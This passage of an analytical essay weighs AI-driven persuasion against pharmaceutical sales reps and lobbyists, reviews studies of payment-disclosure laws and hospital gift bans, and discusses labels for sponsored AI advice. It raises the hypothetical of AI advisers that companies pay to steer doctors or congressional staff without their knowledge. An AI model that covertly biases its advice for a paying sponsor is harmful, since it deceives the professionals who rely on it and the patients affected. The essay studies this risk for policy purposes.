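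Until someone does that, I would use 0.5 to 1 for an AI seller that doctors know is selling, because it can't offer lunch or friendship. A biased AI adviser could have a larger effect, since doctors don't discount what it tells them.

### What cheap contact buys

When each contact costs less, a seller can profitably contact the same doctor more often. Suppose each extra prescription brings $100 in profit, the first contact adds four prescriptions, and each later contact adds half as many as the one before. At Carey and colleagues' figure of $213 per visit, a second visit would lose money because it would bring in only $200. At five cents per contact, every contact through the thirteenth would be profitable. Those thirteen contacts would add almost eight prescriptions, compared with four from a single visit, so most of the new business would come from doctors whom reps don't already see.

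The larger gain comes from doctors whom reps ignore. Suppose another 90,000 doctors prescribe the drug only 20 times a year. A visit to one of them would add 0.8 of a prescription, worth $80, which is too little to justify sending a rep. An AI with half a rep's effect would add 20,000 prescriptions from the original 10,000 doctors and 36,000 from the others. The total of 56,000 is more than the reps' 40,000.

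This assumes that doctors will talk to the AI, and Chen and colleagues show how expensive that assumption can be. Running a conversation cost them about five cents. Getting somebody to have one cost far more:

| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram ads | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| A paid survey site | $2.39 | $48 |

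Of 8,253 people who saw the ad with the reward, fewer than 1% wrote even two messages to the chatbot.

Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading a voter costs $100 with ordinary video ads and less with the chatbot. They assume that the ads would be only 1% as effective in real life as in their experiment, but that the chatbot would lose none of its effectiveness. The 1% figure was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they asked about the ads. With the median answer of 14%, the ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method is cheaper, but the cost of getting attention was measured directly.

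By the same numbers, a biased adviser could have much more influence than an AI seller, because doctors would already be using it. If a drug company invites all 100,000 doctors in the example to chat and 0.9% accept, even an AI three times as persuasive as a rep would gain only about 3,000 prescriptions. An adviser that half the doctors already use would gain 28,000 with half a rep's effect on each of them.

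Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that differences in reach usually matter more than differences in persuasiveness. Popular digital content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, whereas the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. The AI itself is unlikely to refuse sellers' requests. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), four leading models from 2025 agreed to argue the assigned side in every conversation.

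Reach matters less when a few decisions are worth a great deal. If one ruling by a regulator is worth $100 million to a company, raising the chance of a favorable ruling by one percentage point is worth $1 million. The company can afford the best human lobbyist in the country, so saving $213 on a meeting is irrelevant, and it would want AI only if the AI were more persuasive than the lobbyist.

### The argument from quantity

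In the draft paper *Sophistry on Steroids?*, the philosopher Robin McKenna argues that AI persuasion should worry us even if AI never becomes much more persuasive than people. McKenna deliberately considers a favorable case, in which the AI offers real reasons for conclusions that its owner believes.

McKenna points out that most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides. Nobody can think of them all, so people depend on others to supply a fair sample. Producing arguments used to take time and labor, which limited the share any one party could supply. AI removes this limit, but only a few companies have the money and skill to build the systems. Those companies could come to determine which arguments people encounter, even if every argument is sound. McKenna compares AI to the Sophists, teachers in ancient Greece who have a reputation for arguing any side for a fee.

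McKenna's argument is about public debate, but it also applies fairly well to professionals. If two drugs are equally good and a doctor hears ten sound arguments for one and none for the other, the doctor will reasonably prefer the first.

One reply is that producing more arguments does not get more of them read. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect AI to make content easier to produce without making it much easier to change public opinion in a lasting way, partly because most people will still consume little political news. Similarly, a doctor with two minutes to spare reads the same amount whether there are ten arguments for a drug or ten thousand. I find this reply convincing for AI sellers, which must compete for those two minutes, but much weaker for a biased AI adviser, which chooses the arguments the doctor reads in that time.

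Rival persuaders could also restore the balance. Capable models are now free to download, so McKenna's claim that only a few companies can take part looks too strong. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer opponents. But no company earns much by promoting an old generic drug or by advising a doctor to wait and see, so with competition between brands, doctors would still hear too little about either. Hackenburg and colleagues add that when both sides rely on the same AI, its developer gains influence by deciding what it will argue for.

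A doctor could also use AI to check the seller's claims. Asking a second AI for the best evidence against a drug costs as little as generating the sales pitch did. This should work well against omissions, which a busy doctor can easily miss but an AI can easily search for. It fails if the second AI relies on the same lopsided journals, or if the doctor never suspects that the claims need checking.

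A reminder may help with that. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short warning that LLMs can have motives beyond accuracy and may emphasize one side of an issue. A more specific version also told people which side the AI was instructed to argue. The intervention helped, as the title says, but the study was about politics. In the book-choice experiment, a label and a warning made no statistically clear difference.

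### Which other professionals resemble doctors

Four conditions make doctors easy for drug companies to influence. Their options are often nearly equal, so a small push can change which drug they prescribe, and nobody can call the choice a mistake. Someone else pays for the drugs. Doctors get weak feedback, because a patient who does badly on one drug might have done badly on the other. Their prescriptions are recorded, so companies can find the doctors worth targeting and learn which marketing works. The entries below are rough judgments of how far other professions meet these conditions.

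| Profession | Nearly equal options | Someone else pays | Weak feedback | Recorded choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing officers | Often | Yes | Partly | Yes, but seldom open to sellers |
| Judges | Sometimes | Yes | Partly | Yes, in published judgments |
| Legislative staff | Often | Yes | Yes | Rarely by name |
| Regulators | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Final decisions only |

Purchasing officers look most like doctors. A hospital buyer spends the hospital's money on many routine choices a year, such as which of two brands of surgical gloves to order. But the buyer finds out if the gloves tear or arrive late, and large orders may need competing bids and a second signature. An AI seller would therefore do best with small, repeated orders. No published field experiment seems to have tested this.

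The duties to give reasons and hear both sides, and the possibility of appeal, should protect the outcome of a court case. Smaller choices within a judgment, such as which cases to cite, have less protection. In a field experiment described in Irish Legal News' *Wikipedia articles influencing decision-making of Irish judges*, faculty and students at Maynooth University wrote 154 Wikipedia articles about Irish Supreme Court decisions, published half and held back the rest as a control group. Publishing an article increased citations of the case by 25% relative to their earlier level.

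That is about six times the 4 percent for drug marketing, though nobody visited the judges or bought them a meal. Judges, or the people who do research for them, looked for a case and found a convenient summary. The articles also affected the wording of judgments. The effect on citations appeared only in the High Court, not in the two courts above it. The experiment does not show that any case came out differently. Several precedents often support the same point, so a judge can cite a different one without changing who wins. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a free reference source can influence experts trained to weigh sources.

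### Experiments on lobbying

Lobbyists try to influence legislators roughly as drug reps try to influence doctors, and researchers have randomized lobbyists' meetings. For *Social Lobbying* (2022), Grose, Lopez and colleagues worked with a lobbying firm in California. According to Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, they randomly divided the state's legislators into three groups. The lobbyist asked one group to meet at the Capitol and another to meet at a local restaurant, and left the third alone. At each meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a policy and post about it on social media.

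Legislators in the restaurant group were 12 percentage points more likely to express support than those in the other two groups (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023, *The Limits of Lobbying*). The drug data do not separate the effect of the meal from that of the conversation. In this study, the request was the same and the setting made the difference, which is the best reason to put the ratio for an AI seller below 1. However, a restaurant brings more than food, such as a longer and more relaxed conversation, and a social media post is a small commitment for a legislator.

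Camp and colleagues ran four experiments in which three lobbyists gave legislators in two states information about pending bills. In one, a disabled veteran who advocated for veterans briefed legislators in their offices, hoping they would cosponsor bills. In the other three, lobbyists for colleges sent legislators research by email, in one case also by post, and asked for supportive tweets.

| Experiment | Support without the lobbyist's information | Support with it |
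|---|---|---|
| Veterans' advocate, in person, 2016 | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Trade association president, 2018 | 0% | 0% |

Repeated contact did not help either. Legislators who got the college lobbyist's research in both years supported the lobbyist's requests 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for those who got it in neither year.

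These results rule out a large effect, but not one as small as a drug rep's. A 4% increase on 16.3% is less than 0.7 of a percentage point, while the margin of error in the veterans experiment was about four points either way. An effect this small benefits a drug company, because doctors write millions of prescriptions, but not a lobbyist who needs a majority for one bill.

A legislative staffer gave the same veterans briefing to other randomly chosen legislators, who decided to cosponsor 26.7% of the time. Much of the staffer's lead came from which bills the staffer happened to present. After Camp and colleagues adjusted for this, the staffer's effect was 4.0 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. However, an experiment with the same staffer a year earlier had found an increase of about five points, so the effect is probably real. If so, information can sway legislators when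 it comes from a source they consider neutral, even if it has no effect when it comes from a lobbyist. A biased AI adviser would also have the advantage of seeming neutral.

Evidence on actual votes is more limited. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) estimates that lobbying has a modest effect on votes in Congress, using campaign contributions as a proxy for lobbying. It also finds that conservative groups tend to lobby legislators from conservative districts, much as drug reps return to doctors who already like their drug.

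### Getting an official's attention

Before lobbyists can persuade an official, they need a meeting. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested whether identifying people as donors helps them get one. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action asked each of 191 congressional offices to meet with about a dozen of the group's local members, who wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. All the members had donated to political campaigns. CREDO Action called them donors in its emails to a random third of the offices and constituents in its emails to the rest.

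Offices in both groups agreed to some kind of meeting about half the time. But the member of Congress or the chief of staff attended in 12.5% of the offices that knew about the donations (eight offices) and 2.4% of the others (three offices). Despite the small counts, a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. The experiment provides little evidence on whether access changes policy, since only nine legislators signed on to the bill, in equal proportions in the two groups. It does show that senior officials consider who is asking when they decide which meetings to attend. AI can write a meeting request for free, but a sender who hasn't donated would still lack the advantage that donors had.

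Ordinary letters are easier to automate. In 2020, Kreps and Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI. *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, published by Brookings, reports that the response rates differed by only 2%. The rates were virtually identical on gun control and health policy, but legislators answered the AI somewhat less often on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. One AI email introduced "Rebecca Johnson" as a single father. Current models rarely make such mistakes, so the gap has probably closed. However, the experiment measured replies, which are a courtesy, and did not measure whether any legislator changed position.

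Kreps and Kriner also expect officials to discount letters once anyone can produce them in bulk, because officials take a letter as a sign that somebody cared enough to write it. In testimony to Congress, Neblo (2025) estimated that only about one American adult in seven contacts a member of Congress in a given year, and said that even this regularly overwhelms the staff. Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (2026) reports that the lawyers who draft bills for the House of Representatives are struggling with a flood of AI-written proposals, many of them full of errors.

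Regulators have had this problem for longer, because American agencies must usually invite public comments on new rules. The Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on internet regulation in 2017. Only 6% were unique, which made the manipulation easy to spot, but an LLM could make every comment different. *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written. A company may therefore influence a regulator more with one good technical submission than with a million comments.

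An AI system that officials consult themselves does not have to compete with the other messages in their inboxes. At a hearing on constituent engagement, the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) heard that 150 members' offices had licenses for Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and that every office could get them from January. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a congressional aide who was unsure what the rules on AI allow: "I don't know all of them." Nobody has reported that a company paid to bias an assistant that congressional staff use. A company that did so would reach people who draft laws and brief legislators without having to ask for a meeting.

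## What disclosure rules changed

The United States has responded to drug company payments to doctors mainly by publishing them. A disclosure law doesn't stop a rep from buying a doctor lunch, so it reduces influence only if someone behaves differently because the payments are public.

The public, patients and doctors could each act on disclosed payments. Journalists, researchers and prosecutors can search the records for suspicious patterns, and companies that fear bad publicity may cut back their payments before anyone looks. Patients who learn that a company pays their doctor can ask about other treatments or go elsewhere. Doctors may turn down a lunch that will appear beside their name on a website. They can also put less trust in a trial or talk when a disclosure shows that a company paid for it.

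A patient needs to know when their doctor accepts lunch from a drug company, because the doctor is an adviser with a conflict of interest. If a company pays to bias an AI that advises doctors, the doctor receives the advice and so needs to know about the payment. Evidence on how doctors react to disclosures therefore matters more for AI than evidence on how patients react.

### From state laws to a national database

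Several states required disclosure before the federal government did. Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2025), in *From symbolism to substance*, compare their laws:

| Law | Start | Smallest payment reported | What the public could see | Ban on gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | 1994 | $100 | Records on request | Above $50 |
| Vermont | 2002 | $25 | Reports without trade secrets | From 2009 |
| Maine | 2003 | $25 | Totals only | No |
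| West Virginia | 2004 | $100 | Totals only | No |
| Massachusetts | 2009 | $50 | Online database with names | Yes |
| Federal | 2013 | $10 | Online database with names | No |

In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, recommended a national disclosure program, according to the Federal Register (2013). Congress created one in 2010 with the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, part of the Affordable Care Act. Companies began recording payments under the program in August 2013, and the Open Payments website went online in September 2014. Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, cite an official estimate that compliance costs the industry $180 million a year.

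Some payments were public across the country before that. Chen, Levonyan and colleagues (2019), in *Mandatory Disclosure*, used data that twelve drug companies had released from 2009 on, most of them because of legal settlements. Doctors in states without a disclosure law already faced some publicity, so comparing states may understate the effect of disclosure.

### Maine and West Virginia

*Effect of Physician Payment Disclosure Laws on Prescribing* (Pham-Kanter and colleagues, 2012) examines two of the early laws. It looks at statins and at SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, because doctors can easily replace the branded drugs in these classes with generics, as American Medical News (2012) explains. If disclosure made doctors less loyal to brands, the change should have appeared in these classes first.

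To test disclosure laws, researchers compared Maine with New Hampshire and Rhode Island, and West Virginia with Kentucky and Delaware. Medical Economics reports that Maine's law was associated with a fall in branded statin prescribing of 0.8 percentage points relative to New Hampshire and 5.3 points relative to Rhode Island. If the law caused the fall, the two figures should be similar, so much of the larger one probably reflects something that happened in Rhode Island. The researchers found little or no effect in West Virginia, and neither law reduced prescription costs.

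These laws hardly tested public disclosure, though. Companies in both states reported to officials, not to the public, according to RAPS, an association for people who work in drug regulation. A doctor in Maine had no reason to worry that a patient or a newspaper would find out about a lunch paid for by a drug company. Chen, Levonyan and colleagues found that payments in states with confidential reporting looked the same as payments in states with no law, so having to report did not by itself deter companies.

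### Massachusetts

Massachusetts began requiring disclosure in July 2009 and put the records online in November 2010. Two groups of researchers measured what happened to prescriptions.

Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *Let the Sunshine In*, used an insurer's records to compare doctors in Massachusetts border counties with doctors just across the state line in Connecticut, New York, New Hampshire and Rhode Island. INFORMS, which published the study, reported in *Are Disclosure Laws Having an Impact on the Physician Pattern of Prescribing* (2020) that between 2006 and 2011, Massachusetts's disclosure law reduced prescriptions of branded statins by 46% to 54%, branded antidepressants by 50% to 56% and branded antipsychotics by 31% to 32%.

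Yet Li, Wu and colleagues, in *Impact of the Affordable Care Act's Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (2022), cite the same study as finding an 11% fall in branded statin prescriptions. The difference probably comes from how the counts were converted to logarithms. Most doctors write no prescriptions for a given class of branded drug in most months, and zero has no logarithm, so researchers often add one to every count first. If a doctor goes from 0.3 prescriptions a month to 0.15, that is a fall of 50%. With one added, the same change goes from 1.3 to 1.15, a fall of about 11.5%.

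Even if the halving is real, fewer free lunches can't explain most of it. Carey and colleagues found that payments raised the number of patients on a drug by 1.8%, so if every doctor in Massachusetts had stopped accepting them, prescribing should have dropped by only a few percent. Only the estimate by Grennan and colleagues, that a meal raised cardiologists' statin prescribing by roughly 70%, is close to large enough to explain a halving. Prescriptions of generics also fell by 25% to 33%, although their makers seldom pay doctors. Guo and colleagues suggest that doctors became more careful about overprescribing in general. Something unrelated to the law, such as a change in the insurer's membership, could also have reduced all prescriptions in Massachusetts.

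Chao and Larkin (2022), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, followed more drugs over a wider area. They had four years of prescriptions for 262 drugs in nine classes, including statins, antidepressants, sleeping pills and drugs for diabetes and high blood pressure. The 5,730 doctors worked at academic medical centers in Massachusetts, California, Illinois, New York and Pennsylvania. The appendix to their paper gives simple averages for the drugs on sale throughout the four years, in prescriptions per doctor, per drug, per month:

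| | Two years before the law | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branded, Massachusetts | 1.01 | 0.94 | −0.07 |
| Branded, other states | 0.85 | 0.91 | +0.06 |
| Generic, Massachusetts | 1.66 | 1.81 | +0.15 |
| Generic, other states | 0.94 | 1.11 | +0.17 |

Massachusetts doctors wrote 0.94 branded prescriptions but would have written 1.07 if they had followed the trend elsewhere, so the law appears to have reduced branded prescribing by about 12%. Generic prescribing rose almost equally in Massachusetts and elsewhere, which makes this result more convincing than the one from the border counties.

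Using all 262 drugs and a separate baseline for each doctor and drug, Chao and Larkin estimated a fall of 20% in branded prescriptions and 6.4% in all prescriptions. When they added one to the prescription counts and took logarithms, the estimated fall was 1.4%, rising to 12% once they left out drugs that a doctor rarely prescribed. They argue that the 1.4% figure is too low because so many of the counts are zero. Every estimate shows a fall, but the sizes differ enough to warrant caution about using a single number for the law's effect.

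Branded prescriptions fell before the state published any names, so the drop cannot have come from patients reading the database. Chao and Larkin think some doctors changed their behavior to avoid looking biased. Most of the change came from doctors who had prescribed a lot of branded drugs before the law, especially drugs promoted by large sales forces.

That finding seems to contradict UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*, whose subtitle says that high-prescribing physicians were unaffected. The article gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which grouped doctors by the payments they accepted after the law and found that those who accepted the most did not change their prescribing. Both findings can be true. If the law led some heavy prescribers to stop accepting meals, they would drop out of the highly paid group, leaving the doctors who didn't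 mind being listed.

### Disclosure or the gift ban?

The Massachusetts law that made payments public also banned gifts such as pens and mugs, stopped companies from buying doctors lavish meals outside the office, and restricted payments for medical courses, according to MM+M, a trade magazine for medical marketing. Companies also had to let doctors opt out before using their prescribing records for marketing. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Manufacturer Conduct* lists two more requirements, staff training and a yearly internal audit.

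Companies had to comply with most of these rules from July 2009, so comparing the years before and after measures the combined effect of all the rules. If the bans cut branded prescriptions by 8% and disclosure cut them by 4%, the data would show a fall of about 12%, the same as if disclosure alone had caused the whole fall.

The reporting threshold is a reason to doubt that disclosure caused most of the change. Companies had to report only payments of $50 or more, while about 80% of the payments in Carey and colleagues' national data were below $20. An ordinary office lunch would not have appeared in the Massachusetts database, though doctors may not have known that. Cheng and colleagues also cite research by King and Bearman finding that gift bans slowed the spread of new drugs more than disclosure alone did. Hospitals' own marketing restrictions seem to matter less, because allowing for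 them barely changed Chao and Larkin's estimate.

### The national law

The Sunshine Act bans nothing, so it is a cleaner test of disclosure. Li and colleagues compared 549 doctors in border counties of New York, New Hampshire and Rhode Island, where disclosure was new, with 700 doctors across the border in Massachusetts and Vermont, where it already existed. They counted new prescriptions for branded statins from 2011 to 2015, excluding refills.

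New prescriptions for branded statins fell by 2% after the government proposed its rules in December 2011 and by 7% once companies started to record payments. The decline came entirely from the third of doctors with the highest drug spending before the law, who cut these prescriptions by about 15%. As in Massachusetts, most of the decline happened before the public could see any names, and publication changed little. Li and colleagues also added one to the counts before taking logarithms, but they got similar results from a model that uses the counts directly.

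The result is weakened by the arrival of generic Lipitor in pharmacies at the end of November 2011, just before the proposed rules came out. Li and colleagues excluded Lipitor, but a cheap version of it could still have replaced Crestor and other brands. Doctors in the newly covered counties wrote more of these prescriptions to begin with, 0.4 a month compared with 0.1 for the others, so their numbers could fall further. But the steepest fall came in 2013, when reporting began, which the law explains better than generic Lipitor does.

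The largest study, *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026), found much less. It compared Medicare prescriptions for all drugs from 2016 to 2022 by 440,136 nurse practitioners, physician assistants and clinical nurse specialists with those by about 812,000 physicians. Open Payments had covered the physicians all along but has covered the other group only since 2021.

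From 2021 on, the generic share of the newly covered group's prescriptions was 0.23 percentage points higher than the trend among physicians would predict. Nadeem and colleagues call this too small to matter clinically, but it amounts to just under 2% of the group's branded prescriptions, because about 87% of its prescriptions were already generic. That is about the size of the effect Carey and colleagues found for a year of payments. The estimate is uncertain because the two groups were on slightly different paths before 2021 and the pandemic may have affected them differently.

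### What happened to the payments

Disclosure seems to have had less effect on how much companies pay than on which doctors they pay. Chen, Levonyan and colleagues found that in states with public disclosure, payments fell among doctors who accepted less than $100 and rose among those who accepted more. Meals and speaking fees went down, while consulting fees went up.

Their explanation is that doctors find it embarrassing to appear on the list. Suppose a doctor would pay $30 to avoid that embarrassment. A $16 lunch is no longer worth accepting, but a $2,000 consulting fee is, and the company can offer $2,030 to make up for the publicity. Companies then lose the doctors for whom they would only buy a meal, and pay the rest slightly more.

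The national law had a similarly mixed effect. Cheng and colleagues (2024) tracked the meals and travel that AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly, Novartis and Pfizer provided to doctors from 2012 to 2019. In the states around Massachusetts, the number of doctors who accepted meals fell by an average of 888 a year relative to Massachusetts, which already had a disclosure law. Travel payments did not clearly change. In a 2025 study, they found that travel payments fell 44% more in Maryland than in Massachusetts after the national law, but that result comes from two states over four years.

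In *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021) studied the effect of publishing payment records separately from the effect of collecting them. They tracked payments from 16 brands of diabetes drug to 50,000 doctors over 29 months. Average payments did not clearly change when the data went online, and they may even have risen for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed heavily. One possible reason is that companies can also use the database to see what their rivals pay.

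Disclosure has not ended the payments. CMS (2025) reported general payments of $3.33 billion for 2024. In 2025 they rose 18% to $3.92 billion, still less than in 2019 after adjusting for inflation. We can't tell from these totals how disclosure affected payments, because nobody knows what companies would have paid without it.

### How people react to a conflict of interest

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) is the best-known evidence that disclosure can backfire. In the experiment, participants guessed how much money was in a jar of coins and earned more for an accurate guess. They saw the jar briefly from a distance and got advice from someone who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the participant's guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

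| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate by another $4.00. It also made the guessers more suspicious, so they went $6.02 below the advice when they knew about the incentive, compared with $3.35 when they did not. But that extra discount of $2.67 was smaller than the extra exaggeration, so disclosure made their guesses worse. One explanation is moral licensing, in which advisers feel free to exaggerate once the other person has had fair warning.

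Unlike doctors, who can refuse a drug company's lunch, these advisers could not refuse the incentive. In a later experiment, *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers refuse the conflict of interest, and disclosure led more of them to do so. This fits the prescribing studies, in which prescribing changed before the doctors' names were public.

Patients react much less to disclosure. In a field trial at the Cleveland Clinic, Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) sent patients letters about their doctors' industry payments before an appointment. Patients learned about the payments from the letters, but this had little or no effect on their trust in the doctor or on whether they kept the appointment. A patient with an appointment next week has few alternatives, and may take company payments as a sign of the doctor's expertise.

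Publicity may have slightly more effect on the reputation of doctors as a group. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* measured trust in the medical profession on a scale where the average was about 15 points. After Open Payments went online, trust fell by 0.35 points in states where disclosure was new, relative to states that already had it. The comparison group had only 144 people.

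Doctors do take notice when a disclosure concerns evidence they are reading. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues sent internists summaries of trials of three invented drugs, varying the quality of the trial and the funding statement, and 269 replied. The odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug were about half as high if a company had funded the trial as if the National Institutes of Health, a government agency, had. If 50% would prescribe the drug after a government-funded trial, about 34% would after a company-funded one.

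The doctors gave lower ratings to company-funded trials, including the good ones. That is reasonable if companies hide unfavorable results, but it can also lead doctors to reject a useful drug. The setting also differed from ordinary practice, because the doctors were reading a short summary of an unfamiliar drug that named the funder, with no patient waiting and no friendly sales rep present.

### Money paid to an AI company

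Advertising money that a drug company pays to the maker of an AI tool would not normally appear in Open Payments. The U.S. Code's *Transparency reports and reporting of physician ownership or investment interests* requires companies to report what they give to a "covered recipient", or to someone else at the recipient's request or on the recipient's behalf. The Michigan State Medical Society's *Review Open Payments Data Attributed to You by May 15th* (2026) lists physicians, physician assistants, several kinds of advanced nurse and midwife, anesthesiologist assistants and teaching hospitals as covered recipients, but not software companies.

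Because of the same gap, the database would not have shown Purdue's deal with Practice Fusion. Purdue did not have to report the nearly $1 million it agreed to pay for the opioid alert and the related analysis, although a $16 lunch for one doctor goes into the database.

The rules cover indirect payments, such as a gift that a drug company tells another firm to pass on to a doctor. A drug company that bought doctors subscriptions to an AI tool would probably have to report the subscriptions. An ordinary ad in a free tool is different, because the tool's maker decides to offer it free and the advertiser does not choose who gets it.

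Congress could close the gap by adding companies that sell clinical software to the list, as it did with nurses. The records would be most useful if they included the drug, the dates and the type of placement. Researchers could then check whether a tool's users changed their prescribing when a campaign began, as they have done with meals. They could learn very little from a yearly total for each AI company.

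A public list would probably put less pressure on doctors than Open Payments does. Doctors who accept lunch from a drug company may be ashamed to see it in print, but those who type a question into a free AI tool have taken nothing from the advertiser, so they have no gift to refuse and the list would not name them. Any embarrassment would fall on the AI company, which may have hundreds of millions of dollars in advertising revenue to weigh against it.

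### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes transparency duties that start on August 2, 2026. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Organizations that use AI to read people's emotions must tell those people, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must say it is artificial. A similar duty applies to some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

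None of this requires anyone to reveal who paid to influence an answer. A doctor who opens a clinical AI tool already knows it is an AI. The Act would let the doctor confirm that an AI wrote a comparison of two blood thinners, but not find out whether one drug's maker had paid for a favorable description.

Other European laws come closer. The Digital Services Act makes online platforms label each ad and name the advertiser, but legislators wrote it with social networks and marketplaces in mind, and it may not cover a chatbot's private reply. European consumer law bans hidden advertising, but a doctor choosing a patient's drug is acting as a professional, not a consumer.

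### What a "sponsored" label can do

A label would at least have given Practice Fusion's users a reason to check the opioid alert against the guidelines. Kesselheim and colleagues' result suggests that doctors discount evidence when they can see who funded it. But in the book-choice experiment, a label and a warning made no statistically clear difference.

Participants in the two experiments had different tasks. Doctors judging a trial could lower their opinion of it, but someone who gets a recommendation from a chatbot still has to choose something, and the label does not indicate what. People also need to know how large a bias is to correct for it. Suppose a neutral adviser would recommend a drug to 50 of 100 patients, and a sponsored one recommends it to 70, with the same label each time. A doctor who rejects all the sponsored recommendations is wrong about the 50 patients who should get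 the drug, and a doctor who follows them all is wrong about the other 20.

The wording and position of the label should therefore matter. A doctor learns less from "Sponsored" at the top of a page than from a line beside the recommendation that names the company, the drug and what the company paid for, such as a place in the list or influence over the text. Showing the answer the tool gives without the sponsor's material would help even more, because the doctor could compare the two. An AI company can produce that second answer in seconds, which a drug rep could not do.

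## What limits on gifts, visits and advertising changed

A disclosure law still lets doctors accept a free lunch. A hospital can go further and ban its doctors from accepting one, or keep sales reps away from the wards. Many American teaching hospitals adopted such rules from the mid-2000s on. The rules began in different years and varied in strictness, so researchers could compare the hospitals.

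### Nineteen teaching hospitals

Ian Larkin, George Loewenstein and colleagues published the largest study of these rules in the medical journal JAMA in 2017. They followed 2,126 doctors at 19 academic medical centers (hospitals attached to medical schools) in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Pennsylvania. They compared them with 24,593 doctors in the same states who faced no such rules, matched by age, specialty and earlier prescribing. CVS Caremark, which manages drug benefits for insurers and employers, supplied records of 16.1 million prescriptions in eight drug classes.

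The centers introduced their rules at different times between 2006 and 2011. Larkin and colleagues compared prescribing for up to three years before and after each center's starting date. A nationwide event in a single year, such as the expiry of a major patent, is therefore unlikely to be mistaken for an effect of the rules.

Before the rules, the average promoted drug had 19.3% of a doctor's prescriptions in its class. That share fell by 1.67 percentage points (plausible range 1.18 to 2.18), or 8.7%, according to *Prescribing Patterns Change Following Direct Marketing Restrictions*, a press release from the National Institute of Mental Health, which helped fund the study. Psychiatric News' *Restrictions on Pharma Detailing Found to Impact Prescribing Patterns* (2017) reports that the average drug without a sales force gained 0.84 points, and that more than 95% of those drugs were generics.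 The loss and the gain are both averages per drug, so a smaller gain can match the loss if more drugs share it. In a class with two promoted drugs and four others, the promoted drugs would lose about 3.3 points between them and the others would gain about the same.

The change was statistically significant in six of the eight classes, all but diabetes drugs and antipsychotics. WGBH's *Doctors prescribe more generics when drug reps are kept at bay* (2017) reports that it began as soon as the rules took effect and lasted for the 12 to 36 months that the researchers could observe.

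The 8.7% fall is several times the 1.8% rise in patients that Carey and colleagues found in the year after a first payment. The two results are compatible because their study measured what one company gained when it started buying a doctor meals. A hospital rule weakens every company's contact with the hospital's doctors at once, including long-standing relationships and visits without food.

Part of the fall may have occurred because staff at hospitals that restricted sales visits were already turning against drug marketing. Earlier prescription records would not show a change of attitude that had only just begun. Larkin said that the study could not definitively prove causation but was "as definitive as possible" without a randomized trial (Rea (2017), in *Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps’ Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior*).

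### Which rules worked

Eleven of the centers had limits on gifts, limits on where reps could go, and penalties for reps or doctors who broke the rules. Prescribing changed clearly at eight of these eleven, but at only one of the eight centers whose rules lacked at least one of these measures.

If the type of policy made no difference, chance would favor the strict centers this strongly only about 1.5% of the time, even with so few hospitals. However, nobody assigned the policies at random, and a hospital willing to punish its own doctors may differ from others in ways that also affect prescribing. The comparison also can't separate the effects of the three elements. Penalties may account for most of the difference, or they may just be more common at hospitals that took the issue seriously.

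None of the 19 centers shut reps out completely. The most common rule was a ban on meals and other small gifts, and Larkin told Rea that prescribing changed even where sales calls continued. This is some of the better evidence that gifts may matter apart from the sales pitch. It doesn't prove that doctors felt obliged, because a rep who arrives without food may get much less time with them.

Rules can't do much if the people they cover don't know about them. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, a 2026 review, describes interviews with clinical researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, fewer than half of whom could say what their own institution's conflict-of-interest policies were.

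### Meals near strict hospitals

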